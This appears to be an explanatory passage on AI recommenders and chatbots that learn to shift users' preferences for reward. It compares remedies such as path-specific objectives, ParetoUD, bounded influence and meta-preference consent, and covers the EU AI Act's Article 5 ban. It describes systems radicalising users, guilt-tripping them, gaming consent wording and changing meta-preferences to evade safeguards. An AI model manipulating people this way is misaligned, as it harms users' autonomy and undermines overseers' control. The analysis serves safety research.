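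A company would also have to find out users' original tastes. Suppose it estimates them from ordinary records, in which most people who saw B saw it ten times. Their average click rate on B is 0.85 because it reflects the taste they acquired, so a system trained on that estimate goes back to showing B. Carey and colleagues suggest using a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one learned by showing each user only a single post. The second method would correctly give 0.4 for B, but it discards nearly everything a platform records.

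The greater harm is to people whose preferences change for good reasons. Suppose B is a series of piano lessons, and the user takes up the piano with a friend. The user would now click B nine times in ten, but the system still values it at 0.4 and keeps showing A. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start, when he endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

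Measuring preferences again every few months helps only if the person is free to change in between. Suppose Bob, from the earlier example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences. The system then shows him conspiracy content, and if he drifts away from it by chance, the system pulls him back. At the next measurement, he still prefers conspiracy content.

### Blocking one route to the reward

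Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a less rigid method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that designers find it hard to say what they want for it and that deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are one example. They then train the system on the effect its actions have on the reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part.

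The method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. With A as the default, the calculation keeps the user's taste for B at 0.4, so the system has no incentive to show B. But each new decision can start from the user's current tastes. If a friend has got the user interested in the piano, the system can respond by showing the lessons.

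Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the program can push the person into a river. An ordinary program does so, while one with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason.

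"Some other reason" includes the program's own accidents. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then used the short path. A recommender that tries items at random could similarly change someone's tastes by accident and then serve the new tastes.

The researchers also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as a fair reward for good service. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary population-based training, while loyalty changed about as fast and recommendations were almost as accurate. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, seemed effective at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommendations more accurate.

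This fairly clean test of the explanation gave a mixed result. Removing the incentive reduced the drift, so the incentive had caused some of it. The rest continued because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, and even a recommender that chose at random changed them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They also say that the method would fail if the content a user finds most interesting happened to radicalise them.

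Two practical problems remain. Experiments alone can't measure these effects beyond a single step, because no one can show a person a post and also observe how that person would have clicked if seeing it had left their tastes unchanged, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate. It may be fair to reward a news site's system for increasing loyalty, but if a companion app makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye, their loyalty needs protecting.

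### Shortening the horizon

Training that counts only the next response removes the incentive in the original two-item example, and it doesn't require a model of the user's tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that a system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its training counts. But a short horizon fails to prevent clickbait, because it leaves out the later loss of trust. It also blocks good influence that takes time. For example, a tutoring system rewarded only for the next answer isn't rewarded for spending twenty minutes on a difficult idea.

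Training a system on the next response alone also does not guarantee that it will be short-sighted. When a company chooses between versions, it can still select for behavior that improves later results, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

These remedies all differ in which version of a person should score the system when the person changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model to compare them. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, including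 beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, written R_θ.

An objective must then specify which θ judges each step. Over H steps, numbered from 0, three of the simplest choices are

- real-time reward: the sum of R(step t) as judged by θₜ, the person at that step;
- initial reward: the sum of R(step t) as judged by θ₀, the person at the start;
- final reward: the sum of R(step t) as judged by the person at the end, after step H − 1.

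If a single strategy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice of θ doesn't matter. Otherwise the researchers call the situation normatively ambiguous. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants conspiracy content and the converted Bob always wants it.

They compared eight objectives and found a failure for each.

| Objective | Who judges each step | How it can fail |
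|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Pays for changing people into selves that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everyone the person used to be, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks preferences in, or pushes people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
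| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would without it | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the system can still push the person away from it |
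| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning on clicks are closest to the real-time reward objective. The earlier penalty for shifting users' tastes and the path-specific method both roughly match the natural shifts objective.

The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, since an objective that ignores all later preferences seems to leave no reason to change them. The researchers adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it, losing 10 points per step by his new preferences. An assistant that scores everything by Derek's original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is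 miserable. It has an incentive to change his preferences because living the life he originally wanted makes him stop wanting it.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, admits a strategy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the strategies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing strategy is rated higher by some selves and lower by none. This protects Bob, because the original Bob vetoes his conversion. It also blocks the piano lessons. If doing nothing leaves the user with A, the original user rates ten showings of B at 4.0 and doing nothing at 5.0, and so vetoes the showings, no matter how glad the later pianist would be.

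Carroll, Foote and colleagues' counterexamples have only two cognitive states and a handful of actions, with numbers the researchers chose themselves. The examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often. An objective that fails only for people like Derek might still be much better than counting clicks. But the researchers found no objective that works in every case, even when they assumed that the system knows exactly how people judge things and how they change. Better data about users would therefore not solve the problem. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

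### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin object that the redesigned feed, the preference-shift penalty and path-specific objectives all fail to account for whether the user welcomes the change. Two people may click on the same crime serial equally often and differ only in their meta-preference, which is whether they want to like it. One is happy to like the serial, while the other wishes they didn't and has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure.

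People also care how their preferences change. Someone may be glad that a friend's enthusiasm led them to like opera, but would resent being tricked into liking it. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that can predict it will change a user's preferences should get the user's consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say that the interest was a passing whim.

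They acknowledge that a recommender could get around their proposal by changing the meta-preferences first and then obtaining consent honestly. They don't know how easy this would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change even that. If meta-preferences are more stable, changing them should be slow, and only a system with a long horizon would gain from it.

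The consent question is easier to exploit than the meta-preference behind it. A system that scores higher when people say yes has an incentive to learn which wording gets a yes, and the disease problem shows how much wording can matter. To prevent this, designers would have to keep the answers out of the reward or have someone else write the question.

### A limit on how far a system may move someone

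Kanwal and Tran think that trying to prevent influence altogether is hopeless, and criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it. In *Constructive Alignment*, posted in July 2026, they propose instead to let a system pursue the person's wellbeing within limits. One of those limits, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences under the system's strategy π with their preferences under a baseline strategy π₀. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at step t, and d a measure of distance. The gap at step t is

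Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀),

and the system must satisfy two conditions over the whole period from 0 to T:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B is a total budget for influence, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

In the two-item example, let θ be the user's chance of clicking B, and let the baseline be a feed that always shows A. Showing B immediately creates a gap of 0.5. Over ten steps the gaps add up to 4.5, because the first step starts with no gap. With δ at 0.1, the system is not allowed to show B at all. If each showing raised the chance by only 0.05 and the taste didn't fade, the system could show B twice.

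Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance. A system may move someone by the full 0.1 in a single step, but may not move them by 0.15 even over ten years. A limit on speed would have to compare each step with the one before. Even a small, welcome change eventually breaks the budget rule if it lasts, since a gap of 0.1 uses up a budget of 2 in twenty steps. The formula also compares averages, so a company that applied it to a whole audience could miss polarisation, because equal shifts to the left and right would cancel out.

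The choice of baseline matters most. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings, but for a teaching system they would compare the pupil with one taught by a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They also leave B, δ and the distance measure for others to choose, and they haven't tested the proposal on a system.

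Another of their constraints, reflective endorsement, requires that people approve of what happened when they look back at the end of the period. Bob's conversion would satisfy this constraint on its own, because Bob would be judging the change with the preferences the system had altered. The limit on influence gives some protection against this. Kanwal and Tran's θ includes identity and values as well as momentary wants, so a designer could set a tighter limit on influence over identity and values. But the system has to infer all of these from behaviour and language, which it also influences.

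### What users can do themselves

People can also try to steer a system whose objective stays the same. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. One example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer.

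Suppose the singer's songs would keep this person listening for 60 minutes and calm music for 20. If they always accept calm music, they must turn the singer down more than two thirds of the time before the platform gains more from offering calm music. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Everyone else ends up with the playlist that suits the platform. Shirali proves that people don't need to look nearly as far ahead if they can signal disinterest in a way that takes a small effort, such as an extra click.

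In the model, people's interests stay fixed during a session, so it covers systems that exploit a weakness but not those that change tastes. It also leaves the work to users, which would be hardest for those with the least self-control.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead bans certain methods and results, whatever the objective. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" "with the objective, or the effect of materially ..." of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The word "effect" could bring in systems that nobody designed to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

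*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also states that companies must not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited manner. It gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. The provider should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable harm before release. This duty depends on how the chatbot is likely to behave, so it applies even if the chatbot learned the technique in training. After Williams and colleagues' experiments and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings would struggle to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable.

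According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the EU AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before release, including training, but it does cover testing in the real world. A laboratory may therefore train a manipulative chatbot to study it. Systems released under an open-source licence are still subject to the ban in Article 5.

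How far the ban reaches depends largely on how authorities read "significant harm". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists addictive reinforcement schedules among the Commission's examples of exploiting vulnerable people, which Article 5 also bans. In another of the examples, a companion designed to be more engaging, without manipulative or deceptive practices, is unlikely to cause significant harm. The companion apps that made people feel guilty for leaving fall between these examples. Their tactic is manipulative, but keeping someone a minute or so longer is hard to call significant harm unless the time adds up over months.

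The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The guidelines, adopted two days later, are not binding, as Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants the bans read narrowly.

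The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now also evaluate AI models before release and restrict access to them, with separate fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 2 December, new bans took effect under Article 5 on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It is unclear whether any authority has yet brought a case over manipulation.

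Such a case would need different evidence from that in the research. An authority would have to show a manipulative technique, a material effect on behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm, but not that training rewarded the influence. Those requirements suit a chatbot that talks someone out of taking their medication much better than a feed that slightly shifts millions of people's tastes over several years.
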